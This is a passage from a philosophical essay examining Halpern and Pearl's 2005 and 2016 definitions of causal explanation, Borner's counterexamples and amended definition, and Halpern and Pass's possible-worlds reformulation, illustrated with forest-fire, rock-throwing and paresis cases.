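This apparent paradox follows from the difference between the two definitions. Under the modified definition, an actual cause is a minimal set of events whose change would prevent the fire, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. The sufficiency condition concerns a minimal set of events that would guarantee the fire. If either source is enough, we have to remove both to prevent the fire but need only one to produce it. If the fire needs both, removing one prevents it, but we need both to produce it.

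The reversal depends on the modified definition of cause. Under the 2005 definition, the lightning and the match are each a cause by themselves in both stories, so causes and explanations differ only when the fire needs both. One can therefore read the reversal as a drawback of the modified definition as easily as an insight into explanation. With the modified definition, the 2016 cause condition has to accept part of a cause, because otherwise the lightning would not explain the fire when either the lightning or the match is enough to start it.

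### Why one conjunct is enough

The cause condition is also lenient in that only one conjunct of the candidate has to be part of a cause. Halpern and Pass explain that we may have to add conjuncts to make the candidate sufficient in every context, and that these extra conjuncts may play no causal role in some contexts.

A variation on the forest fire example shows what they mean. Suppose that a match alone never burns the forest, and that lightning alone burns it if the wood is dry, but if the wood is damp, only when someone has also dropped a match. The model treats the dampness of the wood as part of the context, and the hearer does not know whether the wood was dry. Lightning alone is not sufficient, because the wood may have been damp and there may have been no match. So the explanation must be "lightning struck and someone dropped a match". But if the wood was in fact dry, the match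 made no difference. Requiring every conjunct to be part of a cause in every context would therefore rule out this explanation, leaving only the useless one that the forest burned because it burned.

Halpern and Pass's own example is a version of the story about Suzy and Billy in which either rock may arrive first. The hearer knows that Suzy threw. She doesn't know whether Billy did, or whose rock got there first if they both threw. That gives three contexts, and the bottle shatters in all of them:

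- only Suzy threw;
- both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first;
- both threw and Billy's rock arrived first.

Either throw is sufficient by itself, because the bottle shatters if we intervene to bring it about. But a throw fails the cause condition if the other person's rock arrived first. "Suzy and Billy both threw" meets the condition, because it is true in the last two contexts and one of the throws is a cause in each. It is also non-trivial, because Billy may not have thrown.

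I am less sure that anyone would be satisfied with this answer than that it meets the definition.

 A hearer who accepts it still does not know whose rock broke the bottle, and Borner builds an objection on a similar case.

### Two senses of "sufficient cause"

The 2005 and 2016 versions both use the phrase "sufficient cause", and it means nearly opposite things. McAreavey and Liu rename the 2005 kind a "weak" actual cause to avoid confusion. In the 2016 sense, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in a setting if

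1. X = x and φ are both true there;
2. some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ there;
3. [X←x]φ is true in every context of the model, whether or not anyone considers it possible;
4. no smaller part of X = x meets the other conditions.

In the example where the fire needs both lightning and a match, and both occurred, the lightning alone is a sufficient cause in the 2005 sense, because it is a but-for cause. It is not one in the 2016 sense, because lightning without a match starts no fire. The lightning, the match and the arsonist's sneeze together are a sufficient cause in the 2005 sense but not in the 2016 sense, because the sneeze is superfluous. Only the lightning and the match together are a sufficient cause in both senses.

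The 2016 definition of explanation uses a weaker guarantee than the 2016 definition of sufficient cause. The candidate has to produce the explanandum in every context in K, but not necessarily in every context of the model. Borner calls this being a sufficient cause "modulo K". This restriction lets the match alone explain the fire to a hearer who knows about the lightning, although the match is never a sufficient cause in the full sense. According to McAreavey and Liu, Halpern also suggests that requiring the guarantee to hold in unlikely contexts may be too demanding.

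Even the full guarantee depends on the model. Borner points out that equations often take background conditions for granted. In a model that leaves out oxygen, a dropped match may guarantee a fire in every context. If the modeller adds a variable for oxygen, the same match no longer guarantees a fire in every context.

### Where the two versions part

The two versions give different results when the hearer believes that two events are correlated but neither causes the other. In an example constructed to show this, a forest burns if there is both lightning and a dropped match, or if there is an unattended campfire: FF = (L ∧ MD) ∨ C. A witness has told the hearer that either both the lightning and the dropped match occurred or neither did. Four contexts are compatible with this.

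| Lightning | Match | Campfire | Fire? | Lightning made to strike | Lightning and match both brought about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no fire | fire |
| no | no | yes | yes | fire | fire |
| yes | yes | no | yes | fire | fire |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | fire | fire |

Under the 2005 definition, we first delete the top row, because the hearer knows that there was a fire. "Lightning struck" is true in the last two rows. With no campfire, the lightning is a but-for cause. With a campfire, it is still a cause in the 2005 sense, because we may suppose that there was no campfire, in which case the fire depends on the lightning. "Lightning struck" has only one conjunct, and the hearer does not know whether it is true. So the lightning alone explains the fire, and so does the campfire alone.

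Under the 2016 definition, we keep the top row if the hearer's K includes it. Making lightning strike there does not start a fire, because it does not make anyone drop a match. So the lightning alone fails the sufficiency condition, and so does the match. The two together pass, and they explain the fire non-trivially, since it might have been the campfire. (The campfire explains the fire by itself under both definitions.)

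The verdicts differ because this hearer would infer from *learning* that lightning struck that someone dropped a match, but *making* lightning strike would not cause anyone to drop one. If it did, say because the arsonist always drops a match when lightning strikes, the model would contain the equation MD = L, and the lightning alone would be sufficient.

Defenders of the 2005 verdict can say that "lightning struck" gives the hearer everything she needs, since she can deduce the match. But then the answer is adequate only because she happens to know that the two coincide. The 2005 definition would itself rule out the lightning as an explanation if she could imagine it striking without a match while a campfire burned down the forest. If she could also imagine a match without lightning in the same circumstances, it would give her the conjunction, as the 2016 definition does. Whether one source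 alone explains the fire should not depend on whether she entertains these possibilities, so the 2016 verdict seems better here.

The 2016 version also has this kind of dependence, since its verdict can change when the hearer's K no longer includes contexts in which the explanandum is false. If we delete the top row of the table, making lightning strike leads to a fire in every remaining context, so the lightning alone explains the fire under the 2016 definition too. Someone who comes across a burnt forest has already ruled out the contexts without a fire, so to apply the sufficiency condition usefully, we have to consider what she thought possible before she saw it.

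The sufficiency condition can also exclude a candidate when the explanandum is true throughout K, but only if bringing the candidate about would make the explanandum false in some context in K. For example, Ben wants to know why there was a fire in June. "There were storms in both months" is an explanation for him under the 2005 definition but not under the 2016 one, because if we bring about storms in both months in the context without heavy rain, the forest burns in May instead of June. Heavy rain alone still fails, because it is not part of a cause if the only storm was in June. But "it rained heavily in April and there were storms in both months" meets every condition, and Ben's other explanation, that the only storm was in June, still counts. I would expect a sensible person to give Ben these two answers, so the 2016 definition does better than the 2005 one on Halpern and Pearl's own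 example.

### What minimality removes

Minimality rules out candidates with unnecessary conjuncts. Where a dropped match is enough to start a fire, "the arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" meets the 2005 cause condition and the 2016 cause and sufficiency conditions. But "the arsonist dropped a match" also meets them, so the longer answer is not an explanation.

Minimality in the 2005 version doesn't depend on what the hearer knows. Suppose she knows that he dropped a match but not that he sneezed. "He dropped a match" fails the novelty condition because she already knows it. "He dropped a match and sneezed" is news to her, but minimality excludes it because the shorter answer still meets the cause condition. This is the right result, since otherwise we could turn any known cause into an explanation by adding an irrelevant fact that the hearer doesn't know.

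Minimality also prevents an explanation from containing its own explanandum. Halpern and Pearl note that this is a problem for Gärdenfors, who requires an explanation to raise the probability of the explanandum. Under his definition, if a fact has any explanation, then that fact together with practically any other uncertain fact also explains it, and does so as powerfully as possible. For example, "the forest burned and the arsonist has a cat" would explain why the forest burned. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the fire is a cause of itself, because preventing the fire prevents the fire, so the cat is superfluous and minimality rules out the combined explanation.

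The remaining candidate is "the forest burned" as an explanation of why the forest burned. The 2005 definition excludes it by the novelty condition, since the hearer already knows that there was a fire. The 2016 definition allows it as a trivial explanation. McAreavey and Liu list it in their examples alongside the lightning and the match, but Halpern's own lists omit it. Allowing it does little harm as long as one remembers that "trivial" covers both empty answers like this one and useful ones, like the match for a hearer who knows about the lightning.

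Minimality does not always remove irrelevant conjuncts. McAreavey and Liu show this with an example of a benzine fire, where the hearer knows that lightning struck and that any match came with benzine. They find four explanations under the 2005 definition: lightning and no match, lightning and a match, lightning and no benzine, and lightning and benzine. These are strange answers, since the absence of a match, for instance, seems to have nothing to do with the fire.

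Adding "and nobody dropped a match" to "lightning struck" excludes a context in which "lightning struck" alone fails the cause condition. Under the modified definition of cause, which McAreavey and Liu use, the lightning is only part of a cause if there was also a match and benzine. The cause condition applies only to contexts where the candidate is true, and the addition makes the candidate false in that context. Minimality cannot then remove the addition, because "lightning struck" fails without it.

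McAreavey and Liu take this as evidence against the 2005 definition of explanation, but it is better evidence against combining that definition with the modified definition of cause. If we use the 2005 definition of cause, the lightning is a cause in all three of the hearer's contexts, and minimality removes everything they found odd. The lightning is not an explanation because the hearer already knows about it. The only explanation left is that someone dropped a match, which is also the only non-trivial explanation under the 2016 definition. (Borner objects to that answer too, because it leaves out the benzine.) So this example gives us little reason to prefer either definition of explanation, provided we use each with the definition of cause it was written for.

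### Why a candidate cannot contain "or"

All the candidates so far have been conjunctions, which excludes disjunctive explanations. It makes sense to say that the forest burned because of either lightning or a campfire, without knowing which. Halpern and Pearl considered allowing such explanations and decided against it.

Suppose the hearer thinks the fire was due to two arsonists, to lightning or to a campfire. "It was two arsonists, lightning or a campfire" is true in every context in K, so she learns nothing new from it and it fails the novelty condition. But any two of the three, joined by "or", would pass. If we add explosions and spontaneous combustion to the model, even longer lists would count as explanations, as long as they left out at least one possible cause. Halpern and Pearl thought this distinction artificial. They also saw no reasonable way to restate the minimality condition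 for disjunctions, since that condition works by removing conjuncts.

They suggest building the disjunction into the model instead. Suppose either arsonist's match is enough to start the fire, and we want "there was an arsonist" to count as an explanation. We can replace the two variables for the matches with a single variable that is 1 if at least one arsonist drops a match, which makes "at least one arsonist dropped a match" an ordinary candidate. But the model can then no longer distinguish the arsonists, so a detective who needs to know which of them to arrest would need the two separate variables.

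Halpern and Pass's restatement of the definition removes the restriction for frameworks that give a meaning to counterfactuals beginning "if A or B were true". In their version, a candidate is minimal if no strictly weaker statement meets the cause and sufficiency conditions. Dropping a conjunct always weakens a statement, so this covers the sneeze, and it works for disjunctions too. It also rules out a specific answer whenever a vaguer one meets those conditions.

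## Doubtful verdicts and proposed repairs

Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation has provoked very little debate, unlike the definition of actual causation that appeared alongside it, which set off a long debate full of counterexamples and rival definitions. Borner considers their account of explanation one of the most adequate and precise available, but remarks that philosophers hardly seem to know it. He presents three cases in which he thinks the 2016 version goes wrong, and proposes a new definition that avoids these problems.

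Borner judges the cases by a rule that he takes to sum up what Halpern and Pearl want. Under this rule, one explains something to a hearer by finding a conjunction that she believes would be a sufficient cause of it (in the 2016 sense) if it were true, and then leaving out whatever she already believes. Borner combines the 2016 definition of explanation with the 2005 definition of cause. Mixing versions caused trouble in McAreavey and Liu's examples, but it is harmless here because the modified definition of cause gives the same three verdicts.

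### The match and the benzine

Suppose a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if an arsonist spills benzine and drops a match: FF = L ∨ (MD ∧ B), where B is 1 if there is benzine. McAreavey and Liu use the same example. The hearer knows that lightning struck and that nobody drops a match without spilling benzine. That leaves three contexts: a match and benzine, benzine without a match, and neither.

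Under the 2016 definition, "someone dropped a match" is a non-trivial explanation of the fire for her. In the only context with a match, the match and the lightning together are a cause of the fire. If a match were dropped in the other two contexts, the forest would burn there too. Borner thinks the explanation should be "someone dropped a match and spilled benzine", because a match without benzine could never burn this forest and she doesn't know that there was benzine. But that explanation fails the minimality condition, since the match alone meets the other conditions.

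The problem comes mainly from the sufficiency condition. Lightning strikes in all three contexts, so the forest burns whatever the arsonist does. Even "nobody dropped a match" meets the sufficiency condition, and only the cause condition excludes it. Minimality then removes the benzine as superfluous.

An example in Chockler and Halpern shows how easy it is to overlook such a borrowed guarantee. The example has three arsonists and three contexts. In the first context arsonists 1 and 2 drop matches, and in the second all three do. One match is enough to burn the forest in both. In the third context two matches are needed, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them. Chockler and Halpern say that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause, in the 2016 sense, wherever both drop one. But arsonist 1's match is enough to guarantee the fire in all three contexts, because arsonist 3 drops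 the other match where two are needed, so the conjunction is not minimal.

One could defend the 2016 verdict on the benzine fire by saying that the hearer can infer the benzine from the match. Borner replies that real people are not logically omniscient, and that a definition like this leaves them with riddles to solve. That reply is weak when the inference takes only one step, especially in a framework that already assumes the hearer has drawn every conclusion from what she knows.

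Borner's better reply is that the definition applies this standard inconsistently. Suppose the agent is unsure whether there was lightning, and add to K two contexts without it, one with a match and benzine and one with neither. In the context with neither, a match alone would not start a fire, so it fails the sufficiency condition, and the explanation becomes "a match and benzine". Yet she can infer the benzine from the match just as easily as before. Whether the explanation must mention benzine therefore depends on whether she already believes there was lightning, which Borner calls arbitrary. It also depends on whether K contains a context without a fire, since the match alone passes again if we delete the only such context.

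Unlike the original verdict, this inconsistency does not depend on anyone's intuitions. The intuitions behind the verdict are not strong, because the hearer already knows of something that would have burned the forest on its own, and it is hard to say what else she should want to hear.

### The dry forest

In Borner's next example, a forest burns if and only if it is dry and there is a match or lightning: FF = D ∧ (MD ∨ L). The hearer knows that the forest was dry and that it burned. She thinks a match or lightning started the fire, but not both, so she considers two contexts possible.

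Dryness is a but-for cause in both contexts, and the forest burns in both, so "the forest was dry" counts as an explanation, though a trivial one. Minimality then excludes "the forest was dry and someone dropped a match". Borner objects that hearing about the dryness does not help the agent identify what started the fire. He grants that David Lewis would accept any information about the causal history of the fire as an explanation. But Lewis also held that more information makes a better explanation, and here the definition rejects the more informative answer.

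This is the least convincing of the three cases. The definition marks the dryness as trivial, and its non-trivial explanations include "someone dropped a match" and "lightning struck", which Borner also accepts. The 2005 definition excludes the dryness because the hearer already knows about it. Even under the 2016 definition, the dryness passes the sufficiency condition only because K contains no context without a fire. If we instead use the contexts the hearer thought possible before she saw the burnt forest, including a dry forest with no match and no lightning, the dryness fails the condition.

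The remaining complaint is that "dry, and a match" should not stop being an explanation merely because the person asking already knew half of it. Borner imagines asking a ranger about a forest fire. If she answers that lightning struck and that the owls slept badly last week, he is baffled. If she answers that lightning struck and the forest is very dry, when he already knew it was dry, she has only said slightly more than necessary. He concludes that a definition has two uses. A program that produces explanations should leave out what the user already knows, but a test of whether someone else's answer is an explanation should allow it.

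### "They both threw"

In Borner's version of the story about Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, each always hits it when sober and always misses when drunk. If both throws are on target, Suzy's rock gets there first. The hearer knows that Billy was sober and considers five contexts possible.

| Suzy sober | Suzy threw | Billy threw | Whose rock broke the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Suzy's |
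| no | yes | yes | Billy's |
| yes | yes | no | Suzy's |
| no | no | yes | Billy's |
| yes | no | yes | Billy's |

"Suzy threw" fails the cause condition because of the second row, and "Billy threw" fails it because of the first. "They both threw" is true only in those two rows, and in each of them one of the throws is a cause. The bottle breaks in every context if we make them both throw, so "they both threw" is a non-trivial explanation. Borner rejects it because someone who accepts it still cannot say whose rock broke the bottle and knows that one of the two throws made no difference.

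Halpern and Pass give an example of almost the same form, in which "they both threw" explains the broken bottle to a hearer who knows only that Suzy threw, but they offer it to illustrate how the definition ought to work. (The paper misprints some context labels, but recalculating gives the same verdict.) They also consider a hearer who knows that both threw and is unsure only about which rock arrived first. For her, "they both threw" still explains the broken bottle, though trivially. A third hearer does not know who threw, if anyone, but knows that two rocks would have arrived together. For her, each throw is an explanation by itself and "they both threw" fails minimality, as with the fire that either lightning or a match could start.

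Borner's objection is strongest when the hearer knows only that Suzy threw. Suppose the hearer thinks the three contexts equally likely, and so is two-thirds sure that Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Learning that Suzy and Billy both threw rules out the context in which Suzy threw alone, and the hearer now thinks either rock is equally likely to have broken the bottle. The supposed explanation has made the hearer less sure what caused the bottle to break.

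In the definition's favour, it admits several good answers along with the poor one. In Borner's model, which has variables for whose rock hit, "Suzy's rock hit the bottle", "Billy's rock hit the bottle" and "Billy threw and Suzy did not" each meet all the 2016 conditions. Some people may find even the poor answer acceptable, since "two children were throwing rocks at it" is an ordinary reply to someone who asks why a bottle is broken.

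In their review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour warn that everyday and legal examples mix judgements about causes with moral ones, and that these judgements can change with how an example is described. They think machines are a clearer test, because there is a fact about which component failed. Borner does well on that test, since an engineer who needs to know which of two components to replace gains little from hearing that both were switched on.

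The problem is that the cause condition requires some conjunct to be part of a cause in each context but allows a different conjunct each time. A repair to this alone would require the same conjunct to be part of a cause in every context where the candidate and the explanandum are both true. "They both threw" would then no longer count as an explanation. "Lightning struck and someone dropped a match" would still count for the forest whose wood may have been damp, because the lightning is a cause of the fire whether the wood was damp or dry.

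Halpern would not have accepted "they both threw" as a *cause*. In the book he considers a variant of his definition that ignores counterfactual scenarios less normal than what actually happened. If it is abnormal for the accurate Billy to throw and miss, the two throws together are the cause under this variant, even when Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern says this result "seems inappropriate".

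### The obedient gang

Some doubtful verdicts come from the definition of cause, so no repair to the definition of explanation would remove them. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang whose leader orders everyone to shoot a victim along with him. The subordinates always obey, and any one bullet would kill the victim. With one subordinate, the equations are Y = X and Z = X ∨ Y, where X stands for the leader shooting, Y for the subordinate shooting and Z for the death.

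Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is a but-for cause, because without it the subordinate would not have shot either. The subordinate's shot is not part of any cause. Halpern told Rosenberg and Glymour that he endorsed this verdict, but they call it "morally intolerable". They grant that the verdict is right for a machine with the same equations, in which one component sticks and drives another, because it identifies the component that needs replacing.

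The subordinate's shot therefore cannot explain the death to anyone who knows these equations. It passes the sufficiency condition but fails the cause condition, and minimality removes it from any answer that mentions the leader. Chockler and Halpern use equivalent equations to show that a fact can guarantee an effect without being part of a cause of it. The 2005 definition of cause does count the subordinate's shot as a cause, since it lets us suppose that the leader did not shoot and the subordinate did. Anyone who shares Rosenberg and Glymour's reaction should therefore change the definition of cause, not the conditions on explanation.

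### Strong actual causes

Borner's own repair begins with a notion he calls *strong actual causation*, similar to one Halpern and Pearl briefly discussed in Part I. Under this notion, a cause should produce its effect without relying on anything outside the causal path between them.

An *active path* is a chain of variables in which each one's actual value is an actual cause of the next one's. X = x is a strong actual cause of φ in a setting if

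1. X = x and φ are both true there;
2. X = x meets the middle condition of the 2005 definition of actual cause;
3. φ stays true with X at x, whatever values we give to the variables that lie on no active path from X to φ;
4. no smaller part of X = x meets the other conditions.

When a fire needs both lightning and a match, the lightning alone is an actual cause but not a strong one, because setting the match to 0 prevents the fire. The lightning and the match together are a strong actual cause. In the benzine fire, the match alone is likewise an actual cause but not a strong one, while "match and benzine" is a strong actual cause. When Suzy's rock hits, "Suzy was sober and threw" is a strong actual cause, since the bottle breaks whatever Billy does.

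The third condition guarantees the effect only in the setting at hand, whereas a sufficient cause in the 2016 sense must guarantee it in every context of the model. But the third condition is stricter about the other variables. The 2016 sufficiency condition leaves them at the values set by the context and equations, which is how the lightning could make up for the missing benzine.

### The amended definition

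To be an explanation, a candidate X = x now has to be all or part of some conjunction S = s that might be a strong actual cause. According to Borner, X = x is a *potential explanation* of φ relative to K if there is such an S = s for which

1. S = s is a strong actual cause of φ in at least one context in K;
2. everything in S = s that X = x leaves out is true throughout K;
3. S = s is not a strong actual cause of φ in some context in K where φ is true.

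If S = s is a strong actual cause throughout K, he calls X = x an *actual explanation*, because the hearer is then sure that it names the cause. A potential explanation is *parsimonious* if no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. He thus has one definition for recognising explanations and a stricter one for producing them.

The second condition determines what an answer may omit. An answer about the benzine fire cannot omit the benzine, because the hearer is unsure of it. An answer about the dry forest can omit the dryness, because the hearer knows about it, but can also include it. The table compares the verdicts.

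| Answer | 2016 definition | Amended definition |
|---|---|---|
| Benzine fire: a match | yes | no |
| Benzine fire: a match and benzine | no | yes |
| Dry forest: the forest was dry | trivially | no |
| Dry forest: a match | yes | yes |
| Dry forest: a match, and the forest was dry | no | yes |
| Bottle: they both threw | yes | no |
| Bottle: Suzy threw and was sober | yes | yes |
| Bottle: Billy threw | no | yes |

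(Dryness does come out as a partial explanation, on a definition that Borner adapts from Halpern and Pearl.)

The amended definition also excludes "they both threw" for Halpern and Pass's hearer, who knows that Suzy threw. For her, "Suzy threw" and "Billy threw" are each potential explanations. Suzy's throw counts even though the hearer knows about it, because she does not know whether it broke the bottle. Borner argues that this is the uncertainty that makes an explanation merely potential.

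The amended definition does better mostly because it first finds a whole cause and then lets the speaker leave out what the hearer knows, whereas the 2016 definition removes everything unnecessary for the fire. Borner points out that the amended definition would give the same verdicts in all three cases if it used 2016-style sufficient causes instead of strong actual causes. He prefers strong actual causes because he later extends the account to causes that do not always produce their effects.

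The last row of the table shows a drawback of the repair. "Billy threw" now explains the broken bottle, although the hearer thinks it possible that Billy threw and Suzy's rock broke it. Halpern and Pearl's basic idea was that an explanation would be a cause if it were true, whereas Borner requires only that it might be one. Someone who learns that Billy threw still cannot say whose rock broke the bottle, which was Borner's own complaint against "they both threw". He can reply that accepting "Billy threw" as the explanation means accepting that Billy's throw was the cause, and not just that it happened. But then the hearer needs to learn both that Billy threw and that his throw was the cause, and "Billy threw" tells her only the first. This is no drawback for a detective listing hypotheses, which is the use Borner has in mind, since he wants to formalise inference to the best explanation.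 For someone who wants her question settled, the 2016 condition is better, at least if the same conjunct has to do the causing throughout.

### Either Suzy or Billy

None of the definitions so far allows the natural answer "Suzy or Billy threw a rock at it". Halpern and Pearl ban explanations that contain "or", mainly because almost any incomplete list of possible causes would then count as an explanation. They reject disjunctive *causes* for a different reason, which Günther reports in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*: they think no cause is truly disjunctive once all the relevant facts are known. That reason does not carry over to explanation, since a person who asks for an explanation does not know all the relevant facts. Halpern and Pearl admit that the case against disjunctive explanations is less clear-cut.

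Their substitute, a single variable for whether anyone dropped a match, can't sensibly be added to a model that keeps a variable for each arsonist. An intervention could then make "someone dropped a match" true while neither arsonist drops one, which makes no sense if they are the only two people in the story. Halpern and Hitchcock's advice against logically related variables rules out this combination, so the modeller has to choose between the vague answer and the specific ones.

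There may even be disjunctive causes in cases where nothing is unknown. In *Disjunctive causes*, Sartorio (2006) describes a train heading towards a person tied to the track. Ahead of the person, the line divides into two tracks that later rejoin. Before the train arrives, Flipper switches it to the left-hand track and Reconnecter repairs a gap in the right-hand one. The train kills the person, as it would have if only one of them had acted. Sartorio concludes that neither action caused the death, and that the cause was the fact that at least one of them acted.

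Günther models this with the equation D = max(F, R), so that the person dies if Flipper flips the switch or Reconnecter repairs the track. The case has the same structure as the fire that either lightning or a match could start. Under the 2005 definition, each action is a cause, while under the modified definition the two actions together are the cause. Sartorio does not think that every case of this form has a disjunctive cause. If someone fires a red paint gun and a blue one at a neighbour's white wall, and the neighbour calls the police, she finds it implausible that he called because of "red or blue" rather than because of the actual graffiti, which both guns produced.

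To allow for Sartorio's train, Günther extends causal models to evaluate what would happen "if A or B". The conditional is true if the effect follows whether we intervene to bring about both, only A, or only B. Halpern and Pass are sceptical of a similar rule by the philosopher R. Briggs because it implies that whatever would happen if A or B were true would also happen if A were true, which most authors reject. Their own approach avoids the issue by leaving the meaning of "if A or B" to whichever theory of counterfactuals the user already accepts.

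### Explanation without causal models

Halpern and Pass reduce the modified definition of cause to three conditions that do not mention variables or equations:

1. A and B are both true.
2. There is some true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
3. No strictly weaker statement than A meets condition 2.

In the case of Suzy and Billy, C is "Billy's rock did not hit". The definition works in any framework that gives counterfactuals truth values. In Lewis's framework, for instance, "if A were true, B would be true" means that B is true in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Anyone using the definition also has to specify which statements may serve as C.

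The conditions on explanation carry over in much the same way. K becomes a set of possible worlds. The sufficiency condition requires that the explanandum would be true if the candidate were, in each of these worlds. The cause condition requires a statement that follows both from the candidate and from some cause of the explanandum, instead of a conjunct that is part of a cause. This statement must not be a logical truth, since a logical truth follows from everything and would connect any candidate to any cause.

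Candidates can now be disjunctions, which undermines Halpern and Pass's own example. If "Suzy or Billy threw" is a permitted statement, it meets the cause and sufficiency conditions in all three contexts for the hearer who knows that Suzy threw. It is also weaker than "they both threw", so the minimality condition rules out that answer. The disjunction is only a trivial explanation, since the hearer already knew it.

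The same thing happens with the forest fire that could have been caused by two arsonists, lightning or a campfire. If we permit the complete list of possible causes as a statement, it meets the conditions and is weaker than any shorter list, so it replaces every informative answer. It is now the only disjunction that counts, although in 2005 it was the only one that would not have counted. We can avoid this by restricting the permitted statements, but Halpern and Pass say they are still trying to understand how the choice of statements affects the definition of cause.

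The abstract definition also applies to statements about beliefs, such as "Alice took the vaccine because she believed it was effective". A modeller could add an ordinary variable for Alice's belief, but nothing in a causal model would connect that variable to what Alice considers possible. The definition also allows nested counterfactuals, which Halpern and Pass say are needed to express some security properties of computer systems.

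The third extension is *backtracking*, or reasoning from a supposed change to what must have been different beforehand. Interventions rule it out because changing a variable leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. But suppose Suzy and Billy always act together, so that in the most similar world where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy had not thrown, so his throw counts as a cause even though Suzy's rock hit first. Including the actual context in C prevents this by keeping the upstream facts fixed.

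Psychologists find that people do backtrack when they judge causes, so it is useful to be able to represent this reasoning. But in explanation, backtracking removes the distinction between making something happen and learning that it happened, which counted in favour of the 2016 definition. If the hearer knows that lightning and a dropped match came together or not at all, lightning alone fails the sufficiency condition without backtracking, because making lightning strike would not make anyone drop a match. With backtracking, the most similar world with lightning may also have a match, and then lightning alone meets the condition.

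In causal models, the abstract definition agrees exactly with the older ones if the permitted statements are conjunctions of ordinary events such as "Suzy threw". Halpern and Pass prove this for the modified definition of cause and for the 2016 definition of explanation, including its distinction between trivial and non-trivial explanations. Borner's three cases are therefore also problems for the abstract definition with this restriction.

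They also prove agreement for possible-worlds structures that closely match a causal model, but only if C can include a limited kind of disjunction, "X has its actual value or this particular other value". For example, Bob can defuse a bomb by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code, which would have prevented the explosion. In a possible-worlds structure, the verdict depends on what he would have done if he had stayed, and he would probably have entered a wrong code. To recover the modified definition's verdict, we have to hold fixed that he either ran away or entered the right code.

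Halpern and Pass think the possible-worlds verdict is arguably better for a 100-digit code, and the modified definition's verdict for a single-digit code. Disjunctions cannot all be allowed as causes, because any true statement would then be a cause of any other. For example, "the arsonist sneezed or the forest did not burn" is true if he sneezed. If that statement were still true and he had not sneezed, the forest could not have burned, so his sneeze would count as a cause of the fire.

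## Explaining to a hearer unsure of the causal laws

Almost every hearer discussed so far has known the right equations and been unsure only about what happened. A fact about what happened may not help someone who does not know that asbestos can cause cancer or that thatch burns easily. Halpern and Pearl therefore give a more general version of their 2005 definition, in which an explanation combines a causal statement, such as "prayers do not cause fires", with a fact of the usual kind. Hempel and Gärdenfors also let explanations include general information, but they meant laws and statistics, not statements about what interventions would do.

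### A causal statement paired with a fact

K now contains settings, so the models in it can have different equations. An answer is a pair (ψ, X = x), where ψ is any formula about the variables and interventions on them. ψ is *valid* in a model if it is true in every context of that model, including contexts the hearer has ruled out, so a valid ψ describes how things work in general. For example, "Prayers do not cause fires" becomes a set of formulas of the form (F = i) ⇒ [P←x](F = i), where F records whether there is a fire and P whether anyone prays. These formulas mean that changing P would not change whether there is a fire.

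The pair (ψ, X = x) explains φ relative to K if

1. φ is true in every setting in K;
2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ (in the 2005 sense, so idle conjuncts are allowed) in every setting in K where X = x is true and whose model makes ψ valid (*cause*);
3. no different pair meets the cause condition while keeping every model that ψ keeps and using only conjuncts from X = x (*minimality*);
4. X = x is false in some setting in K (*novelty*) and true in another (*possibility*).

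If every setting in K has the same model, ψ can be any formula that is always true, and the definition reduces to the basic one.

The cause condition uses the causal statement to exclude models in which that statement is not valid, so the fact has to be a cause only in the remaining models. A fact that is a cause under some laws but not others can therefore meet the condition, provided the speaker also tells the hearer enough about the laws.

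Minimality prevents an explanation from including more than the hearer needs. Suppose a dropped match would be a cause of the fire in every model the hearer considers possible, including some in which prayers also start fires. Adding "prayers do not cause fires" would rule out models unnecessarily, so minimality excludes it. The condition has to compare the models that two causal statements leave open, not the statements' wording. Otherwise we could disqualify any pair by rewriting ψ as an equivalent formula. If one pair has a weaker causal statement and another has a shorter fact, neither disqualifies the other, and both can be explanations.

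The possibility condition has a gap, because it does not mention the causal statement ψ. Suppose a hearer thinks that either model A is right and someone prayed, or model B is right and nobody did. There was a fire in both cases, and prayer affects fires in neither model. Let ψ be valid only in B, and pair it with "someone prayed". The cause condition holds vacuously, because nobody prayed in the only setting where ψ is valid. The pair is minimal, because weakening ψ would bring back A, where the prayer is not a cause. The possibility condition holds too, because the hearer considers it possible that someone prayed and possible that nobody did. The pair therefore meets every condition, although she thinks the combination is impossible and the prayer had no effect. Requiring the fact to be true in some setting in K where ψ is valid would close the gap.

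### Paresis

Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. The philosopher Michael Scriven discussed it in 1959, when nobody knew what distinguished those few from the rest. (Halpern and Pearl note that other factors now seem to be known, but this does not affect the example.) Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, yet we cannot derive the paresis from it and have little reason to expect it. This is awkward for Hempel, who thought that an explanation should give us reason to expect what it explains.

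Halpern and Pearl's model has two endogenous variables, S for syphilis and P for paresis. The exogenous variable U₁ determines whether the patient has syphilis, and U₂ stands for whatever disposes some people to paresis. The equations are S = U₁ and P = S ∧ U₂.

A hearer who knows this model and knows that the patient has paresis considers only one context possible, in which syphilis and the disposition are both present. Halpern and Pearl therefore say that she does not need an explanation. This seems right if she is asking why the patient has paresis at all. But if she wants to know why this patient has it when most others with syphilis do not, the answer is the disposition, which is exogenous in this model, and an explanation cannot mention an exogenous variable. Adding an endogenous variable for the disposition, as with the television that had no picture, does not help. She can infer the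 disposition from the paresis, so the novelty condition excludes it.

For a hearer who does not know the model, Halpern and Pearl give the explanation as the pair (ψ, S = 1), where ψ characterises the model. They do not list the settings she considers possible, but suppose, for example, that she also considers a rival model in which the disposition produces paresis with or without syphilis, so that P = U₂.

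| Model | Syphilis | Disposition | Paresis | Is syphilis a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scriven's | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| rival | yes | yes | yes | no |
| rival | no | yes | yes | no |

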